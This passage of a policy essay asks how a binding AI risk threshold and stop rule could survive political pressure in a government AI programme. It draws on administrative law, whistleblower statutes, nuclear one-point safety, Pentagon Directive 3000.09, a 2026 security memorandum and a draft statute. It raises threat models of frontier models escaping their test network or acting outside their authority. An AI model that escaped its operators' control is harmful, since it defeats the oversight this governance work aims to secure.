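Joseph Accardi asked the government to suspend his deportation. The attorney general's regulations left such requests to the judgment of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that before the board ruled, the attorney general had circulated a confidential list of people he wanted deported that included him. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations were in force, although he had the power to rewrite them.

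A minister who gave a safety board the decision on residual risk by regulation would be in a similar position. While the regulation stood, the minister could not tell the board what to find, and an order to continue without its approval would be unlawful. A civil servant could refuse that order under the wording that Congress added in 2017. A soldier would also have a real argument for refusing, but would risk a military judge disagreeing.

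The protection depends on careful drafting. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to relax procedural rules it had adopted mainly for its own convenience. A useful regulation would require work to stop unless a named body finds the residual risk acceptable, because one that only told officials to "consider" a threshold would leave them free to exceed it.

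A government could also repeal the regulation quickly. Agencies must normally publish a proposed change and invite comments, but federal law exempts military and foreign affairs functions, so a defence ministry might be able to remove the threshold in a day. Only a statute would prevent the executive from removing it. A regulation would still force the government to remove the threshold openly before ordering anyone to exceed it, unless the regulation itself was secret.

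### Reporting a secret breach

Employees have more freedom to report a danger than to refuse an order. The main federal whistleblower law protects civil servants who reasonably believe they are disclosing "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a rule. A model that exceeded a voluntary threshold could well meet that description. If the information is classified, the employee can take it to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (which investigates reprisals) or, in some cases, Congress. The law does not protect a classified disclosure to a journalist.

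Intelligence staff have a narrower route under a 1998 law, which lets them report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and an official could easily describe a dispute over acceptable risk that way.

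The process can also fail at the last step. In 2019 an inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on Justice Department advice, initially withheld it from Congress. Congressional committees obtained it after Atkinson told them it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

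Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the 21 days are longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026. A report could help Congress investigate a breach, but it would often arrive too late to prevent one.

### Resignation as a limit

Civilians can also resign. The Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment" from its priority power, so the government could use that power to order a company to deliver a model, but not to make a particular engineer build it. This gives staff some influence, because much of a laboratory's knowledge about training large models is in its employees' heads.

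OpenAI's employees used this influence in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft after the board dismissed him. He was back within five days. But the employees were defending a popular chief executive and their own shares, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Fewer would probably resign over a risk threshold. When the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team left in May 2024, the company continued without them.

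The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for a secret state programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that it would not. Security officials would not let him discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues. The work continued, and nobody else is known to have left on moral grounds at that stage.

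Secrecy makes mass resignation harder to organise, since employees may not know who else objects or what other teams have found. Their secrecy agreements still bind them after they leave. Resignations also tend to remove the most cautious people first, and would have less effect if AI systems did more of the research. Threatening to resign might delay a programme that depended on a few irreplaceable people, but it would be a poor substitute for the authority to stop the work.

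### Limits on nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Governments have sometimes put firm safety limits on their own most dangerous programmes. American nuclear weapons must be "one-point safe". A weapon's conventional explosives normally have to detonate in a precise pattern to set off a nuclear explosion. An accident, such as a fire or a bullet, might detonate them at a single point instead. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Writing *Y* for the nuclear yield, the rule is:

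P(*Y* > 4 lb of TNT | detonation at any one point) ≤ 10⁻⁶

The limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so officials can't meet it by arguing that accidents are rare or that the country urgently needs the weapon. Weapon designers had learned to take the danger seriously. A safety test in Nevada in December 1957 produced an explosion of about 500 tons, more than 250,000 times the four-pound figure. In later bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), conventional explosives in the weapons detonated and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

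The departments that build and hold the weapons set this limit and judge whether a design meets it. If an existing weapon does not meet the limit, they decide whether to repair it, restrict it or leave it in service. The public may not learn of a defect until much later. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the United States had been secretly repairing nuclear artillery shells in Europe because of a safety defect. Having a precise limit helped experts recognise a problem but did not give outsiders a right to know about it.

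An AI programme could copy the form of the rule more easily than the number. Physicists can test explosives and model the chain reaction, but nobody can yet show that a frontier model's chance of acting outside its authority is as low as one in a million. The programme could still write a rule that starts from an assumed accident, for instance by requiring an assessment of the damage a model could do if it had already escaped its test network.

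Civilian nuclear power has a more independent regulator. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development work, including weapons, to a separate agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The commission can grant exemptions from its rules and normally publishes them with its reasons.

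Congress did not extend this arrangement to the weapons programme, which continued to supervise itself. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the weapons plants, but the energy secretary may reject the board's recommendations. A fixed term does not guarantee independence either. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, and Hanson said he had been given no cause.

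### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The closest existing rule for military AI is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

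Most such weapons need approval before formal development and again before use, each time from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, these officials check that the weapon can keep an attack within the intended time and area and, if it cannot, that it will break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Before use, they check that realistic tests have confirmed this. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, including those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt.

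This resembles the loop in paragraph IV, and officials can decide to stop at two points, but the limit is much looser. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials can therefore accept more risk for a more important mission, which the one-point limit does not allow. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum risk and reliability thresholds and is also one of the three officials who approve development.

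Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require an independent opinion. In its report on the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense cited a statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It inferred that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived the review for those that did, but readers could not tell which.

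Congress has since narrowed that gap. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by replacing the current one. But the notice comes only after the waiver, so a weapon could be in use for a month before the committees learn of it.

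The directive would miss much of what a frontier model does. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so a model that wrote attack code or ranked targets for a human to approve might never go to the three officials for review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more models under review, but only for their use in attacks, and the rule would still not cover the risk that a model escapes during training.

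In June 2026, Trump ordered a new version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, due by 3 September. No public replacement appears to have followed. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the old version, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee has approved its own rules, but they will take effect only if they remain in the annual defence bill, which is not yet final.

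### The national-security directive of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the rewrite of the weapons rule. It also tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". It defines the chain of command as the designated succession of people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". Because the objective must be lawful, an order that broke a binding safety regulation would fall outside the definition, but one that broke only a company's pledge would not.

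The memorandum requires agencies to test their AI systems and ensure that these are reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. But the memorandum sets no level of risk at which work must stop, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and the associated guidance.

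One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovered after delivery that its model exceeded a threshold could warn the Pentagon and decline to supply the next version, but it could not withdraw the model. The government reasonably fears losing a system during an operation, but the clause makes no exception for a dangerous fault.

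The memorandum allows agency heads to waive a contracting rule, but not a safety rule. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes these as companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the memorandum's text also covers suppliers of unreliable systems. An agency head may keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the exception in writing within 30 days to two of the president's assistants.

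So an official needs a waiver to keep working with a cautious company, but not to use a risky model. A classified annex, also due by 3 September, may contain stricter rules. Staff of a state programme could rely on those rules only if cleared to read them.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can waive it | Who learns of a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | The departments responsible for the weapons | In practice, the same departments | Cleared officials, and perhaps the public years later |
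| Civilian nuclear safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under statute | The commission | Normally the public |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | Deputy secretary | Congressional defence committees, within 30 days |
| June 2026 memorandum (rule on ending contracts) | President | Agency heads, for up to a year | Two presidential assistants, within 30 days |

### The dispute over state control

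Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass human abilities by enough to decide wars, and predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that a start-up can't protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that competing companies will not slow down when safety requires it, whereas a national project with a secure lead could use part of that lead to make its models safe. He also thinks it would be reckless to leave such power with a company's chief executive when the state has courts, elections and an established chain of command. He says he would rarely favour this much government involvement in an industry.

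Aschenbrenner's argument about security is persuasive. His argument about the chain of command is weaker, because an order to continue can be passed down the chain as readily as an order to stop. Courts and Congress restrain a president, but they are outside the chain, and secrecy makes it harder for them to act. His project would be safer than a private race only if someone with the authority to halt it did not answer to the person who wanted it finished.

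The case for nationalisation rests more on ownership than on war. The public bears the risk of a catastrophe, so on this view it should control the decision and receive the profits. A state owner would not need to please shareholders or beat a domestic competitor to market, and it could merge rival projects so that a pause did not just help the next company. These advantages would make the promise to stop easier to keep. But a government that depended on the revenue, or had promised voters a military lead, would have its own reasons to continue. Public ownership gives citizens influence only if they can find out what their government is doing with the model.

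Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argued against sweeping government control in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He warned that the surveillance and enforcement needed to control AI tightly could themselves become a serious danger, and he preferred flexible standards, existing law and many competing developers. A state monopoly would remove some useful checks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop work without asking a minister, and the Pentagon could buy from one company when another refused. Thierer's approach is less convincing for a model whose release could cause irreversible harm, because competition gives every developer a reason to release it and courts usually act after the damage is done.

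The disagreement is largely about whether a company competing for a market or a government competing with another state is more likely to ignore a danger. Keeping developers private under a strong regulator would reduce both risks and seems better in peacetime. If a government takes over anyway, the programme will need a binding rule from its first day, because the company's own committees will no longer exist.

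### A rule for a state programme

Britain has a useful model for overruling an official openly. The most senior civil servant in a department is personally answerable to Parliament for its spending. If a minister proposes spending that the official considers improper, unfeasible or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. The minister may give one, but it goes to the national auditor and normally becomes public. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official in charge of overseas aid, objected to financing the Pergau dam in Malaysia and received such a direction. The auditor later exposed the disagreement, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful.

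The same idea could carry the stop promise into an American state programme. Congress would have to enact the rule, so that the executive could not repeal it. A short version might read:

1. The programme must not train, deploy or hand over a model unless an independent assessor has found in writing that its residual risk is below the published thresholds. Without a finding, work stops.
2. The programme may tighten a threshold at any time. A looser threshold takes effect after 60 days' notice to Congress and does not apply to a model already under assessment.
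3. Only the president, in person and in writing, may waive clause 1. The waiver must quote the assessor's finding, give reasons and expire after 14 days. Only Congress may extend or repeat it.
4. No waiver may cover a model that the assessor finds likely to escape its operators' control.
5. The assessor must send each waiver to the responsible congressional committees within 24 hours and announce within 30 days that the president issued one.
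6. Nobody has to obey an order that breaches these clauses, and nobody may punish a person for refusing or reporting it.

The assessor should have a fixed term, a separate budget and no duty to deliver the model. Clause 1 deals with the uncertainty in paragraph IV by making the programme wait when nobody knows whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it also covers a transfer to another laboratory. Clause 6 would apply to soldiers and intelligence staff, whom the civil service law leaves out.

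The person who wants to proceed would have to explain why. Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones takes the opposite approach. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay, and any rejection of a request must come with a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is sensible when a drone is approaching and the equipment is well understood. It is less sensible for a frontier model above its threshold, because continuing may be the more dangerous choice and the effects may reach far beyond the base.

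Suppose the programme has halted a two-month training run because tests suggest the model could help an attacker disable power grids, and its safeguards are too easy to remove. The president then hears that a foreign laboratory may finish a similar model within weeks. He calls the programme's director and orders the run to restart that night.

Under ordinary rules, the director would probably obey. Under the model rule, the call would have no legal effect, and the engineers could refuse to restart until they saw a signed waiver. White House lawyers could draft one in a few hours, so the requirement would delay the president little in a real emergency. But he would have to sign a page that included the assessor's warning, and the committees would receive it the next day. From January, Democrats will control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The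 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Committees that received a notice then would have a motive to ask questions. A committee led by the president's own party might do less with it.

Once the president had signed, the order would be lawful and the staff would have to follow it or resign. The run could continue for 14 days, about a quarter of its planned length, and would then stop unless Congress agreed to more time. This rule is weaker than the promise in paragraph IV, which allows no waiver. A total ban would be closer to the original wording, but a president who believed the country was in danger might defy it, and many officials would help him. A short waiver gives him a lawful way to act, which makes open defiance harder to justify.

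The president might still claim that Congress can't restrict the commander in chief during an emergency. *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, suggests that his power would be weakest when he acts against an explicit statute, and a training run in a domestic laboratory is quite different from commanding troops in battle. But a court might need weeks to reject his claim, and until then the rule would work only if the director and the engineers were willing to refuse the order.

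The president could also dismiss the assessor. The halt would continue while the post was vacant, because clause 1 requires a finding to lift it, but a more compliant successor could make that finding. A fixed term offers limited protection, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. Requiring the Senate to confirm any replacement, and barring acting replacements, would at least delay the arrival of a compliant successor.

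The hardest case would be a model that had already escaped its test network. Clause 4 would rule out a waiver if the assessor thought another escape likely, and the president's advisers would have a strong reason to press the assessor for a milder finding. The engineers who had seen the escape would therefore need to be able to send their evidence directly to Congress.
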